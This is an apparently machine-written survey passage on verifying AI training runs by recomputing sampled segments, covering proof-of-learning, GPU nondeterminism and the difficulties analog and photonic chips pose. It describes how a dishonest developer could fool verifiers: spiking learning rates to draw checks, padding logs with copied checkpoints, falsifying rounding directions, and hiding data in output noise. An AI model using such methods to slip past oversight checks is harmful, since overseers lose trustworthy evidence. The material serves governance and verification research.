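# Verifying AI training runs by re-execution on analog and photonic hardware

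## Training runs, recomputation and analog hardware

Verifying an AI training run means checking a developer's account of which data it used to train a model, in what order, with what settings and with how much computing power. One way to check is re-execution, in which an outside party uses the developer's records to recompute part of the run and compares the result with what the developer recorded. Digital chips suit this method because the same inputs give the same outputs, or very nearly. Analog chips, which multiply numbers with electric currents, charges or light, give a slightly different answer each time they repeat a multiplication. This raises the question of whether re-execution can verify training runs on analog hardware and, if a near-exact match is out of reach, what other evidence a checker could accept.

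The literature calls the party that trained the model the prover and the party that checks its claims the verifier.

### Steps, checkpoints and commitments

A neural network is mostly a long chain of matrix multiplications with simple nonlinear functions in between. The numbers in the matrices are the weights, and training sets them. A training step begins with a forward pass: the network takes a batch of examples and produces outputs, and a loss function scores how wrong they are. A backward pass through the same matrices then works out the gradient, which tells for every weight how the loss would change if that weight rose a little. Last comes the update, which moves each weight against its gradient:

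*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *L* is the loss and *η* is the learning rate, a small number that the developer picks. A large run repeats this step thousands or millions of times.

A network with one weight, *w* = 1, multiplies its input by *w*. The input is 2, the right answer is 3, and the loss is half the squared error. The output is 2, the gradient is (2 − 3) × 2 = −2, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight moves to 1.2. A digital chip that repeats the step gets 1.2 again. If an analog multiplier returns 2.02 for the forward product, a one percent error, and everything else stays exact, the gradient becomes −1.96 and the weight moves to 1.196. The next step starts from this weight, so the error stays in the run.

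A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer state at one point in training. The optimizer is the rule that applies the updates. Its state has to be saved because common optimizers keep running averages of past gradients, and the run can't continue correctly without them. The steps between two successive checkpoints form a segment.

A commitment is a hash that the prover publishes early. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and with a good function nobody can find a second file that gives the same string. The prover can therefore publish a hash of its records and keep the records private, but it can't alter them later without being caught. Changing one bit of a file gives an unrelated string, so a verifier can use a hash to check that a file is the one the prover committed to, but not to check whether two sets of weights are close. For that, the verifier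 needs both sets of weights and a measure of the distance between them.

### Why governments might want re-execution

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that training a useful model and training a dangerous one take the same chips in the same buildings. At most the code and the data differ, and an inspector walking through the data center can't see either. Shavit compares this with uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material and international inspectors check which. A government might want such checks on companies within its borders, and treaty partners might want them on each other, since each would hold back only if it could tell that the other was doing the same. The rules being checked could cap the total computation in a run, forbid certain training data (such as code for exploiting security holes), or limit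 how much reinforcement learning a model receives.

The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. The paper sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness. Those most needed for treaty verification, including cryptographic proof of training, are also the least mature.

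Shavit's design begins with the chip's firmware, which interrupts the work at random moments, copies the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory (a shard) to storage that the prover controls, and computes a hash of the copy. The hash either stays on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to, or is sent with the chip's signature to a server that the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because a prover that knew the moment in advance could swap in harmless weights just before it.

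Inspectors later read the hashes on a small random sample of chips. Shavit gives the example of a run of about 10²⁵ operations that finishes within 30 days on roughly 3,800 Nvidia H100 chips, each taking a snapshot every ten days on average. If the prover owns 100,000 chips, about one in 26 took part, and 95 percent of those will hold at least one snapshot from the month. Around 770 inspections a year then give a 90 percent chance of finding a chip that took part. Shavit estimates that monitoring ten million faster chips worldwide for runs of that size would take about 230 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

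For every hash that the inspectors find, the prover must produce the matching shard and a transcript containing the settings and random seed, the training data in order, and the intermediate checkpoints. The verifier then tests whether that transcript leads to those weights. Shavit suggests that the prover also commit to the data and settings before training starts. The prover doesn't yet know what weights the run will reach or when a snapshot will be taken, so it can't invent a false history to fit a particular snapshot. The recomputation takes place on a neutral, disconnected cluster that both sides trust, and the verifier learns whether the check succeeded without seeing the raw data.

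Verification by re-execution assumes that the data, the settings and the seed almost completely determine the weights. Shavit describes a weight shard as the "nearly-deterministic result" of these three inputs. A shard contains millions or billions of values, so even at one bit per value there would be far more than 2 to the power of a million possible shards, and a given shard won't turn up by accident. If the assumption holds, a transcript with the wrong data should produce visibly different weights. If random variation in the chip also changes the weights, the verifier has to accept a range of outcomes for every honest transcript, and a false transcript may produce weights within that range.

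Shavit notes that even on digital machines, two repetitions of the same training updates would gradually drift apart because of hardware-level noise. This is one reason not to simply rerun everything. A full rerun would also take as much compute as the original and could expose the prover's secrets, and a clever prover could construct a second transcript that ends at the same weights. The proposed remedy is to rerun sampled segments and allow a small mismatch, an idea from proof-of-learning, a scheme for proving ownership of models. Shavit leaves a provably secure version of this check as an open problem, even for digital hardware, where noise is very small.

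### Multiplying with currents

Analog chips are designed to speed up matrix multiplications because these make up most of the computation. According to Peddie (2026) in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, they account for 95 to 99 percent of the operations in inference (running a trained model). The analog core is the part of the chip that does these multiplications.

One common form is a crossbar, a grid of wires with a memory device at every crossing. Each device has a conductance *G*, a measure of how easily current flows through it, and the conductance represents a weight. The chip puts the input numbers on the rows as voltages. By Ohm's law the device at row *i* and column *j* passes a current *G*ᵢⱼ*V*ᵢ. By Kirchhoff's current law the currents that flow into a column wire add up:

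*I*ⱼ = Σᵢ *G*ᵢⱼ*V*ᵢ

That sum is one entry of a matrix-vector product, and the grid produces all the entries at once without fetching any weights from a separate memory.

For example, multiplying the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) by the input (0.5, 1) gives 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 for the first output and 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 for the second. If 10 microsiemens of conductance represents a weight of 1 and 0.1 volt represents an input of 1, then one microampere represents an output of 1. In the first column, devices of 6 and 8 microsiemens pass 0.3 and 0.8 microamperes, which add to 1.1. The second column needs a negative weight, but a conductance can't be negative, so designers add a partner column whose current the circuit subtracts. The main column carries 0.4 microamperes and the partner carries 0.6, so the difference is −0.2.

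### Multiplying with light

A photonic chip can do the same sum with interference. Its basic part is the Mach–Zehnder interferometer. Two beams enter a coupler that mixes them equally, a phase shifter delays one of the resulting beams by an angle *θ*, and a second coupler mixes them again. Apart from a phase shift common to both outputs, the device multiplies the two light amplitudes by the matrix with rows (sin *θ*/2, cos *θ*/2) and (cos *θ*/2, −sin *θ*/2). Setting *θ* to 73.74 degrees gives the matrix above, and amplitudes of 0.5 and 1 come out as 1.1 and −0.2. The squares of the amplitudes add to 1.25 at both the input and the output, since an ideal interferometer loses no light. A plain light detector measures only those squares, so recovering the minus sign requires comparing the output with a reference beam.

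Larger matrices need a mesh of these devices. The review *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (Xiang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to Reck and colleagues, who showed in 1994 how to break any lossless transformation of *N* beams into a series of two-beam ones. That takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 interferometers, or 2,016 for 64 beams. A later layout by Clements and colleagues halves the number of devices that light must cross and tolerates losses better. Weight matrices generally aren't lossless transformations, so designers often split one into two meshes with a row of devices between them that scale each beam separately. Other chips set weights without a mesh, some with microrings, which are tiny loops that each filter one color of light, and others with materials that switch between a glassy and a crystalline state and keep their setting without power.

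### Where the converters sit

A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns each digital input from memory into a voltage or a light amplitude, and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) turns each output back into a number. The computation between the two converters is a physical process that is not recorded.

The ADC rounds its input. Suppose it has 8 bits and covers the range from −2 to just under 2 in steps of 1/64. It reports the outputs 1.1 and −0.2 as 70/64 and −13/64, or about 1.094 and −0.203. If the phase shifter sits one degree too high, the light carries 1.098 and −0.210, and the ADC still reports 70 and −13. At two degrees too high, the second code changes to −14. Rounding can therefore completely remove the effect of a small disturbance, but a much smaller one would change the code if the true value were near the border between two steps. Finer converters round away less of the result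 but use more power. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (Brunner, Shastri and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between converter resolution and energy use across the field.

The analog-to-digital converter (ADC) also matters to a verifier because its output is an ordinary digital number that the prover can store, copy and hash.

### Three designs for training

How much of a training run ever reaches digital form depends on the design of the machine.

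In the mildest case, the chip multiplies in analog but stores the master copy of its weights in digital memory. It loads weights into the analog core when it needs a product, and digital circuits apply the updates. Errors in the products enter the gradients and then the weights, as in the one-weight example. But each checkpoint is an exact list of numbers, so the prover and verifier can start a segment from identical weights, and a hash identifies a snapshot's exact weights, as it does on a GPU.

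Other designs store and update the weights in the analog devices themselves. A crossbar can train this way, with electrical pulses raising or lowering each conductance and no digital master copy. To make a checkpoint, the prover has to measure the conductances, and two measurements a second apart give slightly different numbers and therefore unrelated hashes. Shavit's snapshot then records one reading of the chip rather than its exact state. To restart a segment, the verifier has to write those readings into devices, which adds more error before the first step. If the verifier uses another chip, its devices also differ from the prover's.

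A machine can also pass the output of one layer straight to the next as current or light, which avoids conversion between layers. Such fully analog chains leave the least evidence, because their values are digital only at the two ends. When the final output differs from a recomputed one, the verifier can't tell which layer caused the difference. A fully analog chain can use either way of keeping weights, so it might still have exact checkpoints.

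Shavit's neutral cluster becomes harder to build in all three cases. Even with digital chips, Shavit says that keeping a cluster compatible with the prover's machines "may prove quite challenging". For analog training, the cluster would need chips of the same design or a digital simulation good enough to replace them.

### What analog and photonic chips do today

Companies announced a good many analog and photonic AI chips in 2025 and 2026, nearly all of them for inference.

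Mythic stores weights in flash memory cells and multiplies in place. Its chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, says in *Mythic and Videantis* (Harold, 2026) that the analog part is "a matrix multiplier at the moment", which covers 95 percent of the problem, and that the company took on a digital partner, Videantis, for the rest. EnCharge AI computes with switched capacitors alongside 32 gigabytes of onboard memory. Its EN100 chip, announced in May 2025, is rated at 200 trillion operations per second at about 8 watts, or about 24 trillion per watt. EnCharge's chief executive cites 150 trillion per watt for matrix multiplication alone. Peddie attributes the gap to the rest of the machine, including memory, control and data movement. By November 2026 EnCharge had announced no shipments, price or benchmarks, and Peddie classed the product as "pre-volume".

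*TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) reports that TetraMem, which computes in resistive memory cells, has finished designing a chip that holds up to 64 million 4-bit weights. A language model with 7 billion weights, small by current standards, would fill more than a hundred of these chips. *In-Memory-Compute Research Platform Demo'd at electronica 2026* (Turudic, 2026) describes Weebit Nano's in-memory computing board, which is meant for researchers.

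Q.ANT, a photonic company in Stuttgart, has put its second-generation processors into server modules and installed them at its first customers (Arnold, *Photonische ICs*, 2026). In June 2026 it ran an image generator and a forecasting model on them, according to *Q.ANT Runs Generative AI On Photonic Hardware*, a release in Photonics Online that also mentions first commercial orders and units in use at supercomputing centers in Munich and Jülich. In November it ran a language model on a newer processor paired with an AMD GPU, replacing an attention layer with optical Fourier transforms. Commercial systems that combine the two generations are due in the second half of 2027 (Photonics Online, *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*, 2026).

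Lumai, an Oxford company, is supplying optical servers to a British test laboratory funded by the public agency ARIA. According to a company release in Photonics Online, *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*, the servers handle the first phase of answering a prompt, where the model reads the input, and work best alongside silicon chips that handle the phase where it writes the answer. The company also promises a 90 percent cut in data-center power, which the laboratory has yet to test.

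Much of the other news about photonics in data centers concerns the links between chips. *Inside optical and the battle for scale* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers the industry's move from copper to optical connections, and *Lightmatter Delivers Open Rack CPO Switch And XPU Scale-Up Server* (Photonics Online, 2026) describes Lightmatter's switch and server hardware. These links carry data between digital chips and do no arithmetic, so using them in a training cluster poses no new problem for re-execution.

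Of these products, the closest to training is a chip from the Chinese company Anatrix that solves matrix equations. It represents the equation as a circuit and reads off the answer once the circuit has settled. In experiments with two models, the method reduced the computation needed to update the parameters by 92 and 56 percent, according to Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip* (2026). Updating the parameters is only part of each step in a training run. Laboratory work goes further. Xiang and colleagues list in-situ training, which adjusts the weights on the photonic chip, alongside the usual method of training on a digital computer and copying the weights over. But none of the companies' announcements describes training a large model on analog hardware, and Brunner and colleagues called brain-inspired photonic computing "a primarily academic pursuit"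 in early 2025. Unpublished work may be further along.

Developers could use analog inference chips in large training runs before they use analog training chips. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the developer uses the scores to update the weights. Writing the answers is inference, so a developer could move that part to analog hardware and keep the gradients and updates on GPUs. A verifier could still recompute the updates from the recorded answers, but it could not regenerate the same answers from the weights, so it would have trouble telling whether the model wrote them. The developer also can't commit to the data in advance, because the answers don't exist when training starts. Shavit points out this problem for online reinforcement learning on any hardware.

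## How recomputing sampled segments checks a training run

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the sampled reruns that Shavit's design borrows. The method was meant to let the owner of a stolen model prove that they had trained it, and to let a company that outsources training to other people's computers check that those people had done the work. In both cases the verifier works from a log that the prover keeps during training.

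### The log and the starting weights

Every *k* steps, the prover saves a checkpoint. At every step, it also records which training examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The hashes serve as commitments, so a prover with private data can withhold the examples until the verifier asks for them. The prover encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp.

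The verifier first checks the starting weights, because otherwise a thief could take a finished model, train it for a few more steps, and pass off the stolen weights as a lucky random start. Developers normally draw the starting weights at random from a known distribution, so the verifier runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each layer. The test compares the layer's weights with that distribution and gives the probability that chance alone would produce a mismatch at least as large. Jia and colleagues reject the start if the probability is below one percent. On average, one network failed the test after seven training steps and another after one, when both still classified images barely better than chance. If a run starts from an existing model, the prover must also supply that model's log, and so on back to a random start.

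### Reproduction error and tolerance

To check a segment, the verifier loads the checkpoint at its start, *W*ₜ, and applies the *k* recorded updates to it. This gives a set of weights *W*′ₜ₊ₖ, which the verifier compares with the checkpoint that the prover recorded, *W*ₜ₊ₖ. The distance between the two is the reproduction error:

*ε* = *d*(*W*ₜ₊ₖ, *W*′ₜ₊ₖ)

A common choice for *d* is the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding weights. The segment passes if *ε* is no larger than the tolerance *δ*. In the earlier example with one weight, the analog chip recorded 1.196 and an exact rerun gives 1.2, so the reproduction error is 0.004. With a tolerance of 0.01, that step passes, but a prover's claim to have reached 1.3 fails.

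To find an upper limit for the tolerance, Jia and colleagues train two models with the same architecture and data but different random starts and batch orders. The distance between the two finished models is the reference distance, *d*_ref. The tolerance has to lie between the largest honest error and this distance:

max *ε* < *δ* < *d*_ref

The tolerance must be at least as large as the largest honest error, or the verifier would reject honest runs (false alarms). It must also be smaller than the reference distance, or the verifier could accept the weights of an unrelated model (a miss). No tolerance works if honest errors are as large as the reference distance.

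Jia and colleagues measured both quantities for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The run made 200 passes through 50,000 training images, with 390 steps per pass, for a total of 78,000 steps. Two independently trained models ended 71.4 apart in L2 distance. The table gives the largest reproduction errors as fractions of that distance and as approximate L2 distances.

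| What the verifier recomputed | Error relative to *d*_ref | Approximate L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 0.001 | 0.07 |
| The whole run | 0.955 | 68 |
| The whole run, with deterministic operations | 0.569 | 41 |

Rerunning the whole training with the same starting weights and the same batches in the same order still produced a model almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. Deterministic operations, which are software settings that remove some sources of randomness on a GPU, brought the error down to 0.569, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They didn't produce the same reduction in error on ResNet-50, a larger network, probably because most of its randomness came from other sources. These measurements were made on 2021 hardware and software.

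The error from recomputing a single step is small enough to leave a wide range for the tolerance. In *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), a plain-language account of the scheme, the same team sets the tolerance at about a hundredth of the reference distance. For ResNet-20 that would be about 0.7, roughly ten times the single-step error.

### Why the segments have to be short

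Jia and colleagues explain the failure of the full rerun by adding a noise term to the training update:

*W*ₜ₊₁ = *W*ₜ − *η*∇*L*ₜ + *z*ₜ

Here *z*ₜ is the random error that the hardware and its low-level software add at step *t*. The argument depends on these errors being independent and following the same distribution at every step. Entropy measures how much information it takes to specify which possible outcome occurred. Each step adds the entropy of one error, *H*(*z*), so the entropy of a run grows in proportion to its number of steps.

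Suppose the noise at each step is a coin flip between two values. One flip has an entropy of one bit, so ten steps have ten bits of entropy and 1,024 possible paths. The ResNet-20 run has 2 to the power of 78,000 possible paths, and a rerun of the whole training has practically no chance of following the original one. A verifier that starts from a saved checkpoint and reruns *k* steps only has to allow for the noise in those steps.

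The theorem counts paths but doesn't give the distance between their ends. Entropy would grow just as fast in a run whose errors mostly cancelled out. The case against full reruns therefore depends on the measured value of 0.955 as well as on the theorem.

Shorter segments require storing more checkpoints. Saving every step of the ResNet-20 run would take 78,000 checkpoints, while saving once per pass through the training data takes 200. Jia and colleagues found that once per pass was enough, because the error from recomputing a segment stayed well below the reference distance and below the error from repeating the whole run with deterministic operations. Many developers already save checkpoints that often.

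The entropy argument doesn't depend on where the noise comes from, so it also covers analog chips, where *z* is larger. A verifier can respond to larger noise by shortening the segments, but if it has only checkpoints, a segment can't be shorter than one step. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check smaller pieces when a language model is fine-tuned in the cloud. The provider also records the values that pass between groups of layers in the forward and backward passes, so a client can have a few layers recomputed over a few steps without the rest of the model. The model is divided because the protected processor that does the recomputing can't hold a whole language model in memory. On an analog machine, the same division would reduce the number of noisy multiplications in each check, but only if the machine converts its signals to digital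 form at those boundaries, which a fully analog chain doesn't do.

### Choosing which segments to check

Jia and colleagues have the verifier check the few segments in each pass through the data where the weights moved furthest. This catches a forgery that takes little compute, in which a thief briefly trains a fresh model from a random start, jumps to the stolen weights, and trains those a little further. Every step in the log is genuine except the jump. In the experiments, the jump was about as long as the reference distance and far longer than any real update, so checking the largest update in each pass was enough to find it. Checking the same number of steps at random, 200 out of 78,000, would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

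But a prover that knows this rule can use a very high learning rate for a few honest steps in each pass, and the verifier will use its checks on those steps. Jia and colleagues suggest adding some random checks, which also work better against a prover that faked a sizable part of the run.

If a fraction *f* of the segments is false, a random check lands on a true one with probability 1 − *f*. The probability that at least one of *s* checks lands on a false segment is

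1 − (1 − *f*)ˢ

If one segment in ten is false, 29 checks give a 95 percent chance of catching the prover. If one in a hundred is false, the same chance requires about 300 checks. A run with a million segments needs no more checks than one with ten thousand if the same fraction is false.

The formula holds only if the prover can't predict the sample. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, the provider publishes a single hash that commits it to the endpoints of all its segments before the sample is revealed. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) draw the sample with random numbers from something that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the next block of a public ledger. They also warn against revealing a fixed number of draws gradually during training, because once the last draw is out, the prover can fake the rest of the run without being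 caught.

### When a false segment passes

The formula also holds only if every false segment fails its check. The reference distance, *d*_ref, doesn't guarantee this because it is the distance between two finished models, and one segment moves the weights much less than that. With a tolerance just below *d*_ref, a prover could skip a segment, record the same weights at both ends, and pass.

Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by dividing the reproduction error by the distance the weights move in the verifier's rerun. A skipped segment then has an error of exactly 1, however short it is. To set the tolerance, the verifier trains its own model under the same plan, re-executes segments of that run, and multiplies the largest error by ten.

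The tests used three kinds of small network, with at most about 500,000 weights. The dishonest provers stopped training early and filled the rest of the log with copies of their last checkpoint. With a tenth of the run faked and ten segments checked, the formula predicts that about 35 percent of such runs pass. In the tests, between 31 and 49 percent passed, depending on the network. The highest rate was for an image classifier, where 22 of 45 faked runs passed. In 21 of them, the sample contained no faked segment. In the other, the verifier checked the segment in which the prover had stopped training, after 35 of its 50 steps. That segment passed because its error was 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65.

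For this classifier, the tolerance varied between 0.05 and 0.84 across verifiers because some GPU operations don't repeat exactly. Larger honest errors on an analog chip would raise it further. With a safety factor of ten, an honest error one tenth the size of the segment's movement raises the tolerance to 1, at which point a segment that nobody computed also passes. A verifier could use a smaller factor but would then reject more honest segments.

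Suppose that one segment in ten is false, that the checks are independent, and that a false segment fails its check only half the time. Then 29 checks catch the prover with a probability of 77 percent, compared with 95 percent if false segments always failed. Getting back to 95 percent takes 59 checks, but extra checks also cause more false alarms. If an honest segment fails one time in a hundred and the verifier rejects a run at the first failure, 29 checks reject a quarter of all honest runs, and 300 checks reject 95 percent of them. On noisy hardware, the verifier would do better to count the failures and reject a run only if there are more than an honest run would produce.

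### Re-executing other workloads

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from training to anything that runs on AI chips, and calls it partial workload re-execution. The verifier reruns a random sample of prompts to check inference, recomputes the stretch between two saved states to check a physics simulation, and repeats the analysis of a few candidate drugs to check a drug search. Checking these other workloads matters because a prover could hide a forbidden training run by describing it as one of them. If the verifier can confirm what nearly all of the chips were doing, too few remain for a large secret run.

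Baker and colleagues want a declared workload to have two properties, which they take from Choi and colleagues (2023). It should be faithful, meaning that running it gives the claimed results, and unique, meaning that nobody could in practice have produced the declaration without running the workload. Re-execution tests only faithfulness. For uniqueness, they add constraints on the prover, such as requiring a verifiably random starting point and data order, or limiting the spare computing power it could use to forge a declaration. They say it's unclear which constraints would be enough.

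Baker and colleagues also consider honest runs that don't replicate because the hardware behaves randomly. Their first solution is to remove the randomness, which may add significant overhead, though they expect little for inference. *OPEN-1B* (2026) is a training run built this way. Its arithmetic gives the same bits on different hardware and the order of all its data is fixed, so an auditor can replay any step on one device. The other solution is to model the randomness statistically and look for deviations that it can't explain. This works as long as the random variation doesn't hide the signs of cheating, and Baker and colleagues note that hardware noise was small next to those signs in some of Choi's training experiments.

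Software settings cannot turn off the noise in an analog core. Unless the prover records the noise's effects, the verifier has to model them, and they may be larger than those of the GPU noise in those experiments.

### Re-execution without a shared computer

The verifier also needs a machine for the reruns. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". A newer design from the same organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is meant to work without it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) presents this design as a working draft for other researchers to criticize, and several of the design's parts don't exist yet.

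Taps sit on the network cables that connect the prover's AI servers to the outside. They hash all traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the prover stores the traffic. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the prover must feed the matching data into a sealed auditing environment inside its own data center. This environment contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster repeats the computation, and a result leaves the environment only if all the clusters agree.

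AI accelerators are too complex for even one party to be sure that they haven't been compromised. Each party therefore controls its accelerators through a small, simple device. The device gives them the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed output, so a compromised accelerator can't fake a match. Training is harder to monitor than inference in this design because the taps must either surround the whole training cluster or keep up with the much faster links inside it.

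Cankaya wants the replay to match exactly, and has the prover log whatever affects rounding: the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and the batch size. This is partly because the clusters might otherwise disagree with each other, and partly because a prover could hide messages in any part of the output that the verifier can't predict. When a replay doesn't match, the log may be false, the equipment may be faulty, or the prover may have run something else. Cankaya expects an agreement to collapse quickly if the verifier treats every technical bug as a violation, and wants both sides to decide in advance how they will investigate a mismatch.

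Analog hardware would make both problems worse. Three analog clusters could return different verdicts on the same honest segment whenever its error was close to the tolerance. The prover could also hide data in the noise in its outputs, even if every segment passed.

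## How verifiers deal with nondeterminism on GPUs

A GPU that adds the same two numbers twice gets the same bits both times. GPUs can still get different results for longer calculations because they add numbers in different orders and round after each addition.

In FP16, a 16-bit number format, the order of addition can change the total. Near its largest value, 65,504, FP16 can only represent multiples of 32. Adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 from left to right gives 1. Adding the last two first gives −65,503, which FP16 rounds back to −65,504, so the total is 0. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and one from real chips. The second multiplies the row (65504, 1, −65504, 1) by the column (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001). The exact answer is 0.002. Nvidia's A100 returns 0.0020, but its L40S returns 0, so the L40S lost the two small products when adding them to the large ones.

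A GPU divides a large multiplication among thousands of threads. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that different GPU models divide the work differently, and that delays in reading memory can also change the order of the additions. With deterministic software settings, the paper's training runs repeated exactly on the same GPU model but diverged between GPU models. The final weights from different GPU models were an average L2 distance of 1.1 apart, compared with 133 for runs that used the data in a different order.

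Without such control, even a single machine can produce different results when it repeats a computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which tests a way of proving inference, repeated a language model's inference 20 times on a GPU, and four of the repeats produced different text from the first run.

### Logging the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues have the prover train in 64-bit precision (FP64) and round each layer's output to 32 bits (FP32) in both the forward and backward passes. Two GPUs differ only in the last few bits of the FP64 result, so rounding usually removes the difference.

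Rounding fails to make the machines agree when a value lies almost halfway between two FP32 numbers. For example, if two machines round to two decimals and one computes 0.12499 while the other computes 0.12501, they get 0.12 and 0.13. Rounding has increased the difference from 0.00002 to 0.01, and the next layer starts from the rounded values. The prover therefore logs whether it rounded up or down, and the verifier's machine rounds the same way.

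The prover logs a rounding direction only if the value is further than a set threshold from the number it rounds to. Otherwise it logs "ignore", because copying every rounding direction would cause new errors. For example, when rounding to two decimal places, a prover that computes 0.12001 rounds down to 0.12. A verifier that gets 0.11999 and also rounds down ends at 0.11, although ordinary rounding would have given 0.12.

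With the decisions copied, an honest rerun gives identical weights, so the two sides can compare hashes. Each side arranges the hashes of its checkpoints in a Merkle tree, in which each parent node is the hash of the two nodes below it. If the top hashes match, all the checkpoints match. Otherwise, the two sides follow the mismatch down the tree to the first checkpoint where they differ, which takes ten comparisons for 1,024 checkpoints. A judge then recomputes only the training segment that ends at that checkpoint.

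Srivastava and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch and fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Every pairing of three Nvidia GPU models produced identical weights. Aside from rounding, the team also had to correct for differences in random number generation. The same seed gave different numbers on different GPUs once a request exceeded 40,960 values, so they split larger requests into smaller ones.

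The method added 20 to 40 percent to the prover's time and 30 to 70 percent to the verifier's, compared with a run without rounding or logging. Training at higher precision adds further time. The main overhead is storage. After compression, the log takes 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2, less than a hundredth of a full checkpoint. For ResNet-50 it takes 96 megabytes per step, about as much as a copy of the weights, which adds up to roughly 7.5 terabytes over the run's 78,200 steps. The verifier needs almost none of the log. On average, it corrected about 25 values per step for ResNet-50 and 21 for GPT-2. Rounding five bits more coarsely eliminated all corrections in these tests but lengthened training.

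A dishonest prover could log false rounding directions. If *n* values in the run lie close enough to a rounding boundary, the prover can choose among 2ⁿ sets of final weights. All of them come from the declared data and settings, so the prover can't insert a backdoor of its choice this way. Srivastava and colleagues leave open what else it could select for.

Rounding logs work only if both machines compute the same result up to a difference much smaller than one rounding step. Analog cores don't meet this condition. FP32 numbers just above 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so a one percent analog error spans about 84,000 of them, while copying the prover's rounding direction moves the verifier's result by only one. Rounding to wider steps, say a tenth, would absorb most of the error but leave only about ten levels between 0 and 1. It would be better for the prover to log the outputs of the analog-to-digital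 converters instead.

### Reproducing a GPU's arithmetic on a CPU

*Hawkeye* requires almost nothing extra from the prover, which trains or runs its model as usual and states which GPU it used. The verifier then simulates that GPU's arithmetic in software.

The Tensor Core, the unit that multiplies matrices on Nvidia's chips, is the difficult part. It multiplies two tiles of 16 by 16 numbers and adds the product to a running total. Nvidia has only partly documented how it orders and rounds its additions, so Badash and colleagues worked out the rest by feeding it specially chosen numbers.

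To find the order in which a chip adds 16 products and a running total, researchers pick a group of these numbers, give its members large values that cancel to zero, and set the rest to tiny values. Then they repeat the multiplication with zeros in place of the large values. If the chip adds the group first, the large values cancel without affecting the tiny ones, and both runs give the same bits. Otherwise, some of the tiny values are lost when added to a large partial sum. Trying every possible group showed that the A100's generation adds the running total to the first eight products and then adds the other eight. The newer H100's generation adds all 16 at once.

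Another test repeatedly adds 1, −1 and a third number, making the third number smaller each time until it no longer affects the result. It showed that the older generation keeps 24 bits during the sum and the newer one keeps 25. Further tests showed that the chips cut off surplus bits instead of rounding to the nearest number.

Badash and colleagues built these rules into a simulator. It matched the hardware bit for bit on 100,000 random tile multiplications, covering three GPU generations and three number formats, and also reproduced products of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. Simulating one such product takes 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor. The product needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, which a GPU running at 10¹⁵ operations per second would finish in about 0.14 milliseconds. A verifier could therefore use the simulator only on small samples.

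Training and inference both consist largely of such products, but Badash and colleagues did not test either one end to end. They leave attention and convolutions, two common kinds of layer, to future work.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that a verifier can reproduce inference outputs from Nvidia hardware bit for bit, without slow settings, if the prover records the exact weights, the batch size and similar details. The software must also avoid floating-point atomics, which let threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. The verifier can rerun the work on identical hardware or imitate the rounding in software. If the verifier checks only a sample of the outputs, tens to hundreds of CPUs would be enough no matter how much inference the prover runs.

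Both methods assume that operations happen in a known order that is the same in every run. In a crossbar, all the currents in a column add up at once, so there is no order to discover. Noise also changes the sum from run to run, so *Hawkeye*'s cancellation test would return a different answer each time it was repeated.

### Accepting small differences

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets a tolerance for numerical differences in each operator instead of trying to remove them. An operator is a single operation in the network, such as one matrix multiplication, and the models tested contain between 1,000 and 5,000 of them.

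Each operator has two tolerances. The first comes from the IEEE-754 standard for floating-point arithmetic, which limits the relative error of a single FP32 operation to *u* = 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. When a chip adds *n* numbers *x*ᵢ one after another, the error of the sum is at most about

(*n* − 1) · *u* · Σᵢ |*x*ᵢ|

For 4,096 numbers, this worst-case bound is 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. In practice, rounding errors partly cancel. If they are independent and average zero, a bound of about 4*u*√(*n* − 1) times the same sum holds with at least 99.93 percent probability. For 4,096 numbers, this bound is 16 times tighter than the worst-case one.

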